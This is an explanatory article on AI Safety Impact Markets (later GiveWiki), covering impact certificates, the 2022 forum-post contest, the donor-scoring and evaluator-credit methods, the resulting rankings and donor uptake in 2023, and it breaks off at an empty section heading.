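# AI Safety Impact Markets (GiveWiki): how the crowdsourced charity evaluator worked and why it was scaled back

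## Impact certificates and the team's first market, 2021 to 2022

Dawn Drescher and colleagues built AI Safety Impact Markets to help donors find promising projects in AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The site, renamed AI Safety GiveWiki in autumn 2023, was a crowdsourced charity evaluator. Donors registered their gifts there and earned high scores if they had given early and heavily to projects that evaluators later judged successful. Projects backed by high-scoring donors then rose in the list shown to other donors. The company behind the site was GoodX, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter).

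The scores replaced a more ambitious plan. In 2022, Drescher's team ran a marketplace for shares in the results of charitable work, and its problems there explain much of what it built later.

Both designs start from the cost of vetting. A foundation considering a $5,000 grant to a stranger has to read the proposal, look into the person's record and perhaps ask a specialist, which can easily cost more than the grant. In *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, Drescher (2023) wrote that larger funders generally won't spend much more on vetting a project than on funding it, so they ignore projects that are too small. Individual donors seldom have time to vet projects themselves. Meanwhile, applicants rewrite much the same proposal for each funder.

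### Paying for results

Retroactive funding means paying for a project's results after they exist, instead of paying for a plan. In *Impact Markets* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explained the attraction from his experience of running a grants programme, where he had funded 38 of 656 applications. A grantmaker has to predict which projects will work, often in fields they know little about, while a retroactive funder only has to see which ones worked.

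People need money before they have results, and impact certificates are meant to help them raise it. A certificate is a document that gives its holder a share of any later retroactive funding for a stated piece of work. The person doing the work can sell part of the certificate at the start.

Suppose a researcher needs $10,000 to write a technical report (all sums here are invented). No foundation knows her, but a former colleague does, and he thinks she has an even chance of succeeding. He becomes her seed investor: he pays the $10,000 and receives 60% of the certificate, while she keeps 40%. A year later the report is out and people in the field are using it. A foundation acting as retro funder, the party that pays for results, decides the report is worth $40,000 and buys the whole certificate. The colleague receives $24,000 and the researcher $16,000. If the project had failed, he would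 have lost his $10,000 and the foundation would have paid nothing.

A foundation can save money by paying $40,000 for a report that cost $10,000 to produce. If it expects only one in five unknown applicants to deliver, it would have to give out $50,000 in ordinary grants for each good report, before paying anyone to read the applications. The colleague, who thinks the odds of success are even, expects to get $12,000 back on his $10,000. Both come out ahead because he already knows something about the researcher that the foundation would have to pay to find out. Certificates are therefore of little use for safe projects. Drescher noted that when everyone puts the chance of success above 90%, there is hardly any risk for an investor to take over from the funder.

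Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had already bought certificates in 2015. They reported in *Impact purchase first round results* that they had received eight submissions and paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn on donation matching. Kuhn told his readers that they should now consider the post only half as much of a good deed on his part. Drescher's team instead defined a certificate as an entitlement to future money, which does not require anyone to believe that moral credit can move from one person to another.

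The team consisted of Dony Christie, Matt Brooks and Drescher, who gave up a job as a software engineer in Switzerland for the project. All three came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. By their own account, they spent June 2021 to March 2022 almost entirely on what could go wrong. The article *Toward Impact Markets*, from March 2022, set out the design, its dangers and a range of safeguards. The Future Fund, a grantmaker with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported the team with an investment through its regranting programme. Drescher had at first wanted to put the certificates on a blockchain, mainly to avoid writing code. The team dropped this plan, largely for safety reasons, and in May 2022 launched an ordinary web application that it could switch off at any time.

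### The objection about harmful projects

An investor in an impact certificate can lose only the stake. Ofer, who writes under a first name only, and Owen Cotton-Barratt made this their central argument against such markets in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). A certificate is worth nothing whether its project does enormous harm or has no effect, so an investor seeking profit will treat a possible catastrophe as though it were a harmless failure. Drescher had already named this problem "distribution mismatch", because the investor's losses stop at the stake while the project's possible harm to the world does not.

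Alexander gave the example of a $1 million malaria project with a 75% chance of producing $5 million in benefits and a 25% chance of giving people cancer, a harm valued at $100 million. On average the project does roughly $20 million of harm, so no sensible charity would fund it. But an investor who owns the whole certificate can expect to collect an average of $3.75 million on an outlay of $1 million, because they receive the $5 million if the project succeeds and don't have to pay for the harm if it causes cancer.

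Ordinary grantmaking can also fund a project that most people consider dangerous, but at least one funder has to believe in it. In the discussion that followed, Ofer pointed out that a certificate market can fund a project that nobody thinks is a good idea in advance, because investors need only see some chance that it will turn out well and that somebody will then pay. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried most about work on risks to human survival, where a well-meant project might publish dangerous information or intensify competition between AI laboratories. They also thought the team had a conflict of interest, since people who set up a market might later sell certificates for having done so, and they too would profit if it went well without paying if it went badly. They wanted such work to receive only ordinary, forward-looking grants.

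The team's main answer was Attributed Impact, Drescher's rule that a project's value can never exceed what could reasonably be expected before it began. Under this rule, the certificate for Alexander's malaria project is worthless even in the three cases out of four where nobody gets cancer, because the project's expected harm outweighed its expected benefit from the start. An investor who expects retro funders to follow the rule has no reason to invest in it.

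The team added some practical safeguards to this rule. It could hide or delete any certificate, and it offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt seats on a curation committee. It would start with forum posts, which seldom do much damage and which the forum's moderators had already allowed. It was also willing to pay for exposés of certificates whose sellers had concealed a harm. The team argued that prizes already carry the same danger, since anyone with money and a large Twitter following can promise a reward for a reckless project, yet long-running prize contests do not routinely cause catastrophes. Drescher compared the marketplace to a bazaar where thieves might sell stolen goods, which stops adding to theft once its security is good enough that thieves prefer other bazaars.

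This seems a fair answer within a small market that the team itself policed, but a much weaker one if the practice caught on. Attributed Impact binds only the retro funders who adopt it, and a certificate's price depends on the most generous buyer investors can imagine, even a careless one. The team thought few people would stake serious money on the mere hope of such a buyer, but it conceded, in a passage it cut from its contest announcement, that no mechanism could prevent one from turning up.

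The rule was easy to miss in that announcement, which came out shortly before Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's article. Christie, Drescher and Brooks (2022) led with the slogan "Pay for outcomes, not for promises" and mentioned Attributed Impact under the heading "Other less important details". Ofer objected that readers would think retro funders simply buy whatever results they like. Drescher replied that the request for "non-risky" posts already covered the point, and that the team's long explanations got very little engagement. That was a reasonable reply for a contest with small prizes, but Ofer answered that short, simple instructions spread more easily than long ones, so later retro funders might adopt the simple rule without the safeguards. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's article then made the same argument against relying on Attributed Impact.

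Retro funders are also prone to hindsight bias. They have to reconstruct how risky a successful project seemed beforehand, and will tend to underestimate the risk. Ofer accepted that this hardly matters when judges read a post within weeks of its publication, since they know little more than the author did. But Drescher expected later rounds to run for a year or two, and retroactive funding gets its advantage from waiting that long. The safety of a quick trial is therefore little evidence that the mature market would be safe. For the most consequential projects, even a perfectly honest attempt to reconstruct the risk may not be enough. Ofer doubted, for example, that anyone could say reliably whether founding OpenAI was a good bet.

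Other readers suggested ways to make investors risk losing money if a project did harm. One proposed that everyone in a project post collateral, which a retro funder could destroy if the project proved harmful. Another version would require insurance against the harm, an idea Drescher liked. Both need someone all sides trust to estimate the damage in money, and a rival marketplace could attract traders by requiring neither. Ofer showed with a short calculation that betting against bad certificates does not work. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well, and its certificate will then sell for $1 million, the certificate is worth $100,000 today. Anyone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average, even if they are right about the harm.

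Drescher still disagreed with the critics. In her 2023 FAQ, she described the remaining dangers as "black swan" risks, very bad but highly unlikely, and was confident that careful moderation would keep them off the team's own platform.

### The summer 2022 contest

The team tested the marketplace with a contest on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. According to the announcement, the team and other funders would spend about $10,000 on shares in certificates for forum posts. Authors could enter any post they had published in May or June 2022, and judging would follow in July. A certificate covered only the post, so an author who wrote about a charity could not sell the charity's achievements. Authors could refuse an offer or negotiate.

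For legal reasons the team left out seed investment, and it told entrants not to take money in advance or promise anyone a share of the profits. That left only two of the three parties in the technical report's example, the researcher and the foundation. In July, before the results were in, Alexander called the arrangement equivalent to giving prizes for good posts. He thought it would at best encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

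Drescher described the judging and the outcome in a post-mortem, *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*. The judges had planned to use the Utility Function Extractor, a tool that derives a scale from users' estimates of how many times more valuable one item is than another. Drescher found that she already had a rough value in mind for every post and was calculating the ratios from those values, so she entered them directly into a spreadsheet. The team then averaged the judges' figures and converted them to dollars by estimating what it would have cost to find and hire someone to write a post of similar quality, using the early budgets and output of the research organisation Rethink Priorities as a guide. When in doubt, the team chose a low figure and expected authors to bargain.

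Buying 20% of each certificate, or 20,000 shares, cost roughly the available budget, which implies a combined value of about $50,000 for the chosen posts. The nine posts listed include pieces on the race to build the atomic bomb, training health workers to prevent newborn deaths, and a shortage of factories for plant-based meat. Austin Chen and his company Manifold Markets took half the shares the team bought.

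Most authors accepted, which surprised Drescher. In earlier, smaller trials, authors had such high hopes for the long-run value of their work that they were reluctant to sell at such prices. One author negotiated a higher price, and another had said from the start that she would not sell. Two posts raised safety concerns. The team spent a few extra hours on one and decided it was probably beneficial. Drescher leaned slightly towards thinking the other was harmful, though not catastrophically, and the team excluded it. Curation was workable because there were about twenty forum posts to read and none was very dangerous.

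The team was disappointed by how few entries were new. Because the rules admitted existing posts, it had expected about 60% of the entries to be old and 40% to be new, but only 3 of the 20 valid submissions (15%) were new. Drescher was fairly sure that the contest had helped bring about those three. The other 17 posts had been written without it, so nothing their authors received could have caused the work.

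Twenty entries is a small number, and the design probably kept it low. Submitting an old post took a minute or two, while writing a new one took days, for an uncertain reward of a few hundred dollars. Banning old posts would not have shown the judges which new posts would have been written anyway. A retro funder needs to know this if it wants to cause good work and not only recognize it.

Drescher concluded that seed investors, which the market lacked, would have shown whether the prospect of retroactive funding helped bring work about. Founders don't sell shares cheaply if they can avoid it. The researcher in the invented example sold a stake for $10,000 at the start that later brought $24,000. If she could have written the report without that money, she would have done better to keep the whole certificate and collect $40,000. Her willingness to sell is evidence that she needed the investment,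 and therefore that the prospect of retroactive funding, which attracted the investor, helped make the report happen. The evidence is not conclusive, since a cautious founder might sell just to avoid the risk, and Drescher allowed that other mechanisms might serve the same purpose. Still, she came to regard seed investment as crucial, and as one of the main advantages of an impact market over a prize contest, because it funds people who could not otherwise afford to try out their ideas.

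For legal reasons, the team had left out the part of the design that it now considered indispensable. At the end of the post-mortem, Drescher mentioned two ways forward. The team could find professional funders who already ran prize contests and work with them, or it could set the market aside for a time and first build something useful for donors and the projects they support.

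## How the platform turned donations into recommendations

At the start of 2023 the team replaced certificates with scores. When a seed investor pays for part of a project, other people learn that someone with money at stake believes in it. The team thought people could learn much the same from a donation, which avoids the legal problems of investment because the donor expects no money back.

### Why the team gave up certificates

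Drescher wrote in her FAQ that only accredited investors, roughly rich people and institutions, could legally trade certificates in the United States. If the team helped these investors find one another, it would break the rules for broker-dealers, the firms licensed to arrange securities trades. She thought solving this for one country could easily cost more than $100,000 in legal fees and might still fail.

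A regulator might take an interest in certificates like the invented one for the technical report. Under the Howey test, US courts treat something as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others, which fairly describes the colleague who bought part of the certificate. In a discussion of a different scheme, which compensated backers of failed fundraisers, Drescher remarked that a legal battle with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would be very expensive even for the winner. The SEC's staff can issue a no-action letter, an assurance that they will not recommend proceedings against the recipient. AngelList, a website that matches startups with investors, has such a letter, but Drescher did not expect to get one.

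*What happened to impact markets*, a later retrospective by a founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, suggests that charitable founders could avoid the problem more simply by setting up ordinary companies and selling shares in them.

Even a legal market would have had little to trade. Most projects needed between $10,000 and $100,000 to start, and Drescher estimated that all the shares in even the most successful ones would almost never be worth more than $1 million to $10 million. Only a fraction of those shares would be for sale at any time, too few for an order book or a futures market. Issuing certificates also required founders to define their plans, name their contributors and promise never to sell the same work twice, and few would do this without a good chance of getting money. After months of outreach, the team had found two interested funders, one of them Scott Alexander,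 but both then lost most of their funding because it depended on the Future Fund.

The shortage of funders was probably the most serious of these problems. A company with enough money can hire lawyers to handle the legal ones. But a certificate, unlike a score, needs a buyer, so it is worthless under any law if nobody will ever pay for the results.

The team modeled its long-term plan on the voluntary carbon credit market, where an auditor checks that a project has met a standard, such as keeping a certain amount of carbon dioxide out of the air, and the project receives credits it can sell. *The Retroactive Funding Landscape* (Drescher, 2023) compares certificates to equity, since each belongs to a single project, and credits to commodities such as gold, whose sellers do not have to register every project with the SEC. With credits, one company could do the legal work for everybody, and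 all projects would share one large market. But the team could not yet afford to start that work with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates commodity derivatives in the United States. It settled for scores, reasoning that investors on a site like AngelList already treat a rising valuation much like a score.

### From gifts to scores

The platform depended on project scouts, donors who registered their gifts to influence its recommendations. A scout entered the date and amount of a donation on the project's page, and could add whose recommendation had prompted it. According to *Regrant up to USD600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki* (October 2023), the charity then received a notice and could veto a false entry. If the project was not yet on the site, the scout could persuade its founders to join.

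Scouts could also import gifts from earlier years. Drescher and Colbourn (2023) wrote in *Play Regrantor* that the team would eventually accept only gifts made in the past month. A charity evaluator can learn whose judgement to trust from old gifts, such as a donation made in 2019, whereas old posts had been a problem in the 2022 contest.

To calculate a donor score, the platform first gave each donor a share of the credit for a project. A larger gift earned a larger share, and so did an earlier one. Only the order of the gifts mattered, so the second donor was second whether a day or a year had passed since the first. When the project was finished, evaluators scored it. The platform multiplied each donor's share by the project's score and added up the results:

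**Donor score = (share in project A × score of A) + (share in project B × score of B) + …**

The team described the share only in words and did not publish the function, so an outsider could not work out how a first gift of $100 compared with a third gift of $1,000. The discount for donating late was the same for every project, however much money the project needed. Drescher tried setting a funding goal of about $100,000 per project, with a discount ten times sharper beyond it, but found that the results changed too little to justify the added complexity.

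In a 2023 talk, *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, Drescher illustrated the calculation with two imaginary projects. Alex gives to Antiviral Algae on the first day, Avery on the second, and Ash, who gives a lot, on the third. Ryan, Rowan and River support Rainwater Refinement in a similar pattern. The evaluators award Antiviral Algae 200 points and Rainwater Refinement 100. Drescher gave no shares, so the shares in the table and everything calculated from them are invented.

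| Donor | Gift | Share (invented) | Project score | Donor score | Points for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Antiviral Algae, largest | 45% | 200 | 90 | 6 |
| Alex | Antiviral Algae, first | 35% | 200 | 70 | 5 |
| River | Rainwater Refinement, largest | 45% | 100 | 45 | 4 |
| Avery | Antiviral Algae, neither | 20% | 200 | 40 | 3 |
| Ryan | Rainwater Refinement, first | 35% | 100 | 35 | 2 |
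| Rowan | Rainwater Refinement, neither | 20% | 100 | 20 | 1 |

Ash comes first and Alex second, as in the talk. With these shares, Avery also finishes ahead of Ryan, who was quicker but chose the weaker project.

The platform then used these track records to rank projects that were still raising money. As Drescher (2023), in *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*, explained, a project's support depended on the size and earliness of its donations and on the scores of the people who made them. She did not publish the exact function here either, but the general form was:

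**Support score = sum over all gifts of (weight for size and order × weight of the donor)**

By late 2023, a donor's weight depended on their rank rather than directly on their score. Drescher explained in comments that the top donor had only one point more influence than the next, as in the last column of the table. Suppose Ash and Avery support a new project, Ryan and Rowan support another, and all four gifts count equally for size and order. The projects receive 9 points and 3 points. If Ash's donor score were 9,000 instead of 90, the result would be the same. Drescher chose ranks because she assumed that wealth is spread far more unequally than expertise, so raw scores would have given rich donors too much influence.

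The platform also left a donor out of a project's score if that donor had more than 90% of the influence over it. A project with only one donor would therefore get no points from the gift until other donors with some standing joined in. The rule stopped one person from pushing a project up the list alone. It also weakened the platform where it had most to offer, because other donors are likely to miss a new project that only one well-informed person has discovered.

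### Influence instead of profit

On the platform, the colleague who backed the technical report would have donated his $10,000 and risen in a ranking. His reward would have been influence over other donors, who might follow him if they trusted his record. Drescher suggested that a $100 gift could direct $100,000 from others in this way. She called scouts "quasi-regrantors", after the regrantors whom some foundations allow to give away part of their money.

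Scouts could get money only from prizes. A funder might offer the top donors cash, or a budget to pass on to projects of their choice. Drescher hoped that a substantial number of people would one day live on such prizes. They would make small, clever donations and earn the money back several times over, but he wrote that this was not yet possible in early 2023. On GiveWiki's home page, *Your Crowdsourced Charity Evaluator*, the team promised scouts cash for their work "one day, laws permitting".

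The scores were meant to be the first of three phases. In the second, once the site had about 100 monthly active users, the team wanted to introduce impact credits as play money. Top donors would receive credits and could use them to act as evaluators, which would gradually shift power away from whoever paid for prizes. The team's own evaluators would stay on in case donors with good foresight had bad ethics. In the third phase, people would trade impact credits for dollars. Governments and foundations could place standing orders for credits, and profit-seeking investors would fund projects hoping to earn credits they could sell.

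When Drescher and Colbourn advertised the first phase in May 2023, a reader, Linda Linsefors, asked whether this was still an impact market. She supported the idea of a fundraising platform, but that was mostly what she saw. Drescher replied that it was probably a market to the extent that Metaculus, a forecasting website where people earn points for accuracy, is one. Metaculus prefers to call itself a prediction aggregator, so she suggested that her site might be an "impact aggregator". The team had considered a different name, but it seemed unwise to drop the word "market" only to bring it back a year later. The team did drop the word that autumn, when the site became GiveWiki.

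Linsefors was right about the first phase. The platform pooled what many people knew, as a market does. But successful investors in a market also end up with more money to invest, while successful scouts gained only more followers. Scouts with good judgement but no savings also couldn't raise money against a future reward. The platform still lacked the seed investors who had been missing from the 2022 contest.

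### What the score encouraged

A donor's score is a sum, so it measures how much successful work they have backed and shows little about how often they were wrong. Leaving failures out of an imported record would not raise the score, since a project with no points adds nothing to it.

This encouraged donors to give to many projects, especially under a variant the team tried in 2023, which counted only the order of gifts. Suppose a donor is the first to give to fifty projects, at a dollar each, and the evaluators award ten of them 100 points and the rest nothing. With the 35% share from the table, she scores 350. A careful donor who is the first to give to three projects, all awarded 100 points, scores 105. The standard score partly discourages spreading tiny gifts, because they earn a smaller share, but it favours donors with more to give.

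Drescher had tried the variant because one large early gift to an outstanding project could otherwise keep a donor at the top for years. She also tried a score that counted only the past year's donations, which solves that problem without encouraging dollar gifts. The later switch to ranks limited how much more influence one donor could have than the others, but a donor who gave indiscriminately to many projects could still reach the top.

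A donor could also raise their score by making safe choices. If a respected organization listed its next paper as a new project, the first donor would earn a first donor's share even though everyone expected the paper to be good. In a certificate market, the organization would charge a high price for a stake in such a paper, leaving the investor little to gain, but the score had no equivalent of that price. The score also counted only registered gifts, so a donor who seemed to be first might have been tenth.

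Donors who supported a bad project lost their money but no points. In the spring of 2023, Drescher had suggested that evaluators might value a harmful project at what they would pay to undo it, which would have allowed negative scores. By the autumn, evaluators were dividing a fixed budget of points among projects, so a harmful project could score no lower than a harmless failure. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt had raised the same objection to certificates. The objection is weaker here because nobody could sell a stake at a profit and the team removed projects that looked harmful.

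Attracting other donors to a project did not in itself improve a donor's score, because the evaluators judged the project's work and not its popularity. Manifund later built a demo without this safeguard. In *Check out our demo at impact-exchange.org*, the value of an early gift depends on how much later funders gave. GiveWiki's scouts had to predict what the evaluators would like, so their choices were only as good a guide as the evaluators' judgment.

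An AI safety researcher pressed this point in the discussion under *AI Safety Impact Markets*, another posting of Drescher's talk. The researcher argued that existing funders already favour steady work with visible results, and that a score based on early evidence of success would push people further in that direction, even though the most valuable research might be an unobvious idea whose importance nobody can recognize for years. Drescher answered that large funders also rely on visible track records, and that many people on her platform would otherwise leave the field for lack of money rather than do bolder research. She added that the incentives were barely strong enough to get founders to spend five minutes posting a proposal they had already written.

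That is a good defence of the platform at its size in 2023, and the researcher agreed that a small version would probably do more good than harm. But almost all the benefit the team hoped for depended on growth, and a larger platform would give researchers more reason to choose work that evaluators could easily praise.

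## What the evaluators did and what the rankings showed

Only three people made the judgements behind the scores in the first two rounds, so they could settle matters on a call. For the third round, whose results Drescher published on 11 November 2023, the team recruited ten people, including Linda Linsefors, who had asked in May whether the platform was still a market. Drescher and two colleagues "may also have pitched in". Some of the recruits never found time to evaluate anything, but Drescher listed all ten so that readers could not match comments to their authors.

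The team chose projects that had joined the site, were accepting donations, and had annual budgets it roughly estimated to be in the five or low six figures. The evaluators mostly considered work from 2023, but also considered earlier work if a project had produced too little that year.

### Scores for outputs, credits for projects

The evaluators began by scoring single outputs, such as papers, for quality and impact. For past events such as conferences, they had to rely on recordings or attendance figures. A video from the podcast The Inside View about AI takeover served as a reference. If an evaluator scored the video unusually high, Drescher could scale down that person's other scores.

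After eight weeks, ten outputs had more than one evaluation, and only two of those had more than two. AI Safety Support and AI Safety Events ranked far ahead of the rest, but their lead was based on evaluations by one or two people. One evaluator estimated that a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had about 300 times the impact of the reference video. Drescher suspected the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of many uncertain estimates is probably too high. More evaluations would have helped expose wild guesses, but there were too many outputs and too few evaluators.

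The team therefore used the wiki credits it had collected at the same time instead. Each evaluator had 1,000 credits to divide among whole projects in proportion to the projects' past impact. The fixed budget limited how much one enthusiast could boost a project, since even an evaluator who thought it was worth 300 others had only 1,000 credits to give. Drescher decided to use only credits in the next round, and to list a few outputs to help evaluators who did not know a project.

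Evaluators had to ignore the work's cost and difficulty but consider whether somebody else would have done it anyway. FAR AI, which researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, published a paper on training language models with human preferences. One evaluator liked it but suspected that the big AI companies might have published something similar if FAR AI had not. An evaluator of an audiobook from the Center for Reducing Suffering counted only what it added to the printed book, which was not much.

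In keeping with Attributed Impact, evaluators were also told to consider what a project's expected value had been before it began, so that a bad project would not score highly through luck. This is difficult for someone comparing about twenty projects, because they have to find out what happened, imagine what would have happened otherwise, and then set the outcome aside to estimate how likely it had been.

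Some evaluators also had ties to the projects. Drescher said that focusing on AI safety had let the team recruit evaluators from its own networks. One of the ten, Konrad Seifert, co-founded one of the evaluated projects, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation that works on international policy. Another evaluator praised the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, often called the EA Hotel, partly because they found it reassuring to have somewhere to live if they could not find a job.

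The team calculated the credits so that an abstention would not lower a project's total. It averaged the credits a project had received, multiplied the average by the number of evaluators, and normalized the results. For example, if nine evaluators gave a project 50 credits each and a tenth abstained because she worked there, adding the credits would give 450, the same as if she had given the project no credits. Multiplying the average of 50 by ten gives 500. Drescher's published instructions did not specify when an evaluator should abstain, and Drescher did not report who had abstained.

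### Why the favourites and the recommendations differed

FAR AI and AI Safety Events together received almost 30% of the credits. FAR AI also tied for first place in the platform's recommendations, which did not include AI Safety Events. The table shows results for a few projects.

| Project | Wiki credits | Support score, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 1,768 | 213 |
| AI Safety Events | 1,457 | not recommended |
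| Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research | 842 | above 200 |
| AI Safety Support | 695 | 212 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 490 | 213 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 96 | above 200 |
| Alignment Research Center | none listed | 212 |

Credits affected the recommendations only through donors' scores, so a project could rank highly without impressing the evaluators or even being in the round. Nine of the 18 recommended projects with more than 200 points were missing from the credits table. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute came last in that table but was still recommended.

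Some of this was intentional, since credits were based on finished work and support scores were not. But Drescher explained that AI Safety Events, the evaluators' second favourite, was missing from the recommendations because the platform had too little data on donations to it, and she asked its past supporters to register theirs. The Center for the Study of Existential Risk, the Campaign for AI Safety and the AI X-risk Research Podcast were also missing, though each had more credits than the Simon Institute.

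Other projects were missing because they were not openly raising money. A reader noticed that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had a support score of 208 but did not appear in the ranking. Drescher replied that the site ranked only projects with some kind of donation page, and that the team had found none for Lightcone. A page inviting donors to get in touch would have been enough.

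Drescher warned that the small differences at the top were probably uninformative, because new data or a change to the algorithm could easily reverse them. FAR AI and the Simon Institute were only one point ahead of five other projects, so one more registered gift might have changed the order.

On the day the results came out, a reader writing as calebp was "very confused" about what the ranking meant and how much it should change anyone's mind. Calebp asked whether the published comments explained the scores. The comments on AI Safety Support, for instance, praised a page of useful links and a Slack workspace where people heard about opportunities. Drescher advised against focusing too much on the credits, which the calculation needed as a starting point. She thought of the ranking as a measure of endorsement that gave more weight to donors with good track records.

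That clarified the ranking, but not whether the comments explained the credits. They probably explained little, since most were about single outputs, whose scores the team had set aside. Calebp then asked whether FAR AI had been about as impactful as AI Safety Events over the past year. Drescher said yes, except that the events were from 2022, because the project had paused in early 2023. This boldly compares a research organisation with a series of meetings. The published credits total 10,856, so the comparison probably rested on the impressions of about eleven people.

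### Why neither ranking measured cost-effectiveness

Drescher gave calebp two reasons for telling evaluators to ignore costs. The team had no cost data, and marking down an overpriced project would count its donors' mistake twice, because they had already lost the chance to use the money better elsewhere.

Her second reason makes sense for donor scores. Suppose two projects earn 500 credits each, one after spending $50,000 and the other after spending $500,000. Donors to the more expensive project share the same credit among ten times as much money. But the credits table shows the two projects as equal, even though the cheaper one achieved ten times as much per dollar. The support score does not correct this, because it also leaves out what a project's results cost.

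Donors also couldn't tell from either ranking what their next $1,000 would achieve. Drescher would have liked to estimate how the value of extra money falls as a project receives more, using something like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process. But the platform had data on only some of each project's donations. Projects with poor records would have seemed to need money most, so the method would have rewarded poor record-keeping.

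### The December list and the large funders

On 7 December, in *The GiveWiki’s Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season*, Drescher (2023) recommended FAR AI, the Simon Institute and the Alignment Research Center, which works on making future AI systems share human interests. The center's entry on the site covered only its theoretical work, but some of the donations behind its score were made before the center separated that work from its testing of AI models. Drescher therefore suggested reading the recommendation as applying to the whole center.

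By then the platform had data on 220 donors and 88 projects, but only 36 of the donors had supplied their own records. The rest came from public sources, mainly Vipul Naik's collection of donation data and the published grants of several large funders. Drescher warned that these sources were biased towards well-known organisations, so a project with a low score might well deserve a better one.

The top 22 projects scored between 186 and 213. Drescher found such small differences plausible because so much about AI safety is uncertain, and large ones would have made her suspicious. When a reader asked why scores dropped sharply after the 22nd project, Drescher attributed the drop to missing data and the 90% limit on a single donor's influence, since many of the lower projects had one high-scoring donor and hardly any others.

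The drop therefore reflects the donation records more than the projects. Fifty-five of the 88 projects had scores that rounded to zero. The close scores at the top are also less convincing as a sign of real uncertainty, because the platform's weighting of donors might have produced them even if the projects differed a great deal.

The same reader wondered whether the public donor ranking was complete. It showed only 22 of the 92 donors with scores above zero, because donors could choose to stay hidden. Drescher disclosed that the top three donors in the full ranking were Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety), the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the Future Fund. Drescher had imported the Future Fund's public grants, so they still counted a year after the fund collapsed along with FTX.

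This is an odd result for a platform meant to find projects too small for large funders to vet. Drescher acknowledged that fund grants had heavily influenced the top three, which "basically indicate that these projects are popular among EA-aligned grantmakers" (EA stands for effective altruism). A newcomer could still use the list as a convenient summary of what well-informed funders had supported. But much of that information was already public, and a project that large funders have already supported may need a small donor's money less.

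These funders had less influence further down the list. For donors who wanted something less orthodox, Drescher suggested Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which each had 209 points with little or no help from professional grantmakers in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy accounted for 29% of the influence on the Center on Long-Term Risk's score, Tallinn for 10%, and seven other donors for the remaining 61%. Weighting donors by rank probably helped limit the large funders' influence. With 92 donors in the ranking, the one in 46th place would have about half of Tallinn's weight, however much richer Tallinn was, although the size of each gift also counted.

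### The objection about unreliable feedback

More donation records would have fixed many of these problems, but not the one raised by the AI safety researcher who had worried about rewarding visible results. This researcher had started out on their own savings, received a couple of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, and then worked with MATS, which trains people in AI safety research. They argued that nobody can reliably tell whether technical alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, is making progress.

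A market can correct itself when people eventually find out who was right, as when a restaurant investor learns within a few years whether the business makes money. The researcher argued that in alignment, people may not know for a long time whether a project did any good. Even two weeks of careful analysis by Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, would not produce a reliable verdict on a project. Training new researchers is no easier to judge, because its value depends largely on whether they bring a solution closer.

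Evaluating work afterwards helps a little, because evaluators know slightly more than the donors did. But they would still be "measuring our guesses against our guesses", and the system would seem to work because the guesses tended to agree. The researcher was less worried about campaigns to pause AI development, which are messy but happen in a setting people understand fairly well.

Drescher thought she was probably even more pessimistic about measuring impact. She thought a project's expected value might be undefined even in principle, and nearly impossible to calculate if it wasn't. She was more hopeful that judgements would improve with time. She also felt that experienced AI safety researchers were better than most people at deciding what to work on, so the platform should help fund them rather than try to steer them. In her view, researchers could first build a reputation with work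 others appreciated, then use that reputation to raise money for ideas nobody yet understood.

This is a good argument for trusting researchers but a weak defense of the donor scores. If evaluators can't measure impact, a high score mainly shows that the donor agrees with them, which is likely when both belong to the same small community. A newcomer might reasonably prefer that community's opinion to a blind guess, but agreement within it is weak evidence that the work makes AI safer.

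Another reader proposed giving each donor several scores, perhaps one for reducing the risk of human extinction and another for reducing the risk of extreme suffering, so that donors could follow people who shared their values. The reader admitted that early evidence of impact could still differ from the impact itself. When the researcher asked how the system would correct its mistakes, Drescher said that it was too early to decide, but that she would eventually want advice from people who knew what had gone wrong with carbon credits.

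The November results included a project of the kind the researcher had in mind. QACI is a mathematical proposal for giving an AI a goal that would be safe to pursue. An evaluator found it very hard to read and very unlikely to work, but thought it would be highly valuable if it did. QACI received 158 credits, while the AI X-risk Research Podcast, a series of interviews with researchers about their ideas, received 566. The evaluators may have been right about both projects, but the first donor to QACI would have earned less than a third as much as the first donor to the podcast for a gift with the same share. It could take many years to find out which donor made the better choice.

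## Uptake, the retreat of early 2024, and the comparison with Manifund

It would take years to learn which early donors had been right, but the team needed people to follow the rankings straight away, because scouts had little reason to register gifts otherwise. Throughout 2023, Drescher therefore asked donors to enter their approximate annual donation budgets in a short form, and she published the totals.

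| Date in 2023 | Stated budgets | Interested donors | Projects on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | about $200,000 | not given | not given |
| Between May and October | $391,000 | 38 | 46 |
| October | $614,401 | about 50 | not given |
| 11 November | $700,000 | not given | 106 |

These were the budgets of people who had expressed interest, not money that had reached projects. Drescher and Greg Colbourn wrote in May that the $200,000 was "far from committed", since the donors might prefer projects elsewhere. Colbourn had firmly promised a further $50,000, but only for projects working towards a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). In its October announcement, GiveWiki told scouts that they would probably move less than 10% of the total. Only 14 users were then trying to influence the recommendations.

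### What a project could expect

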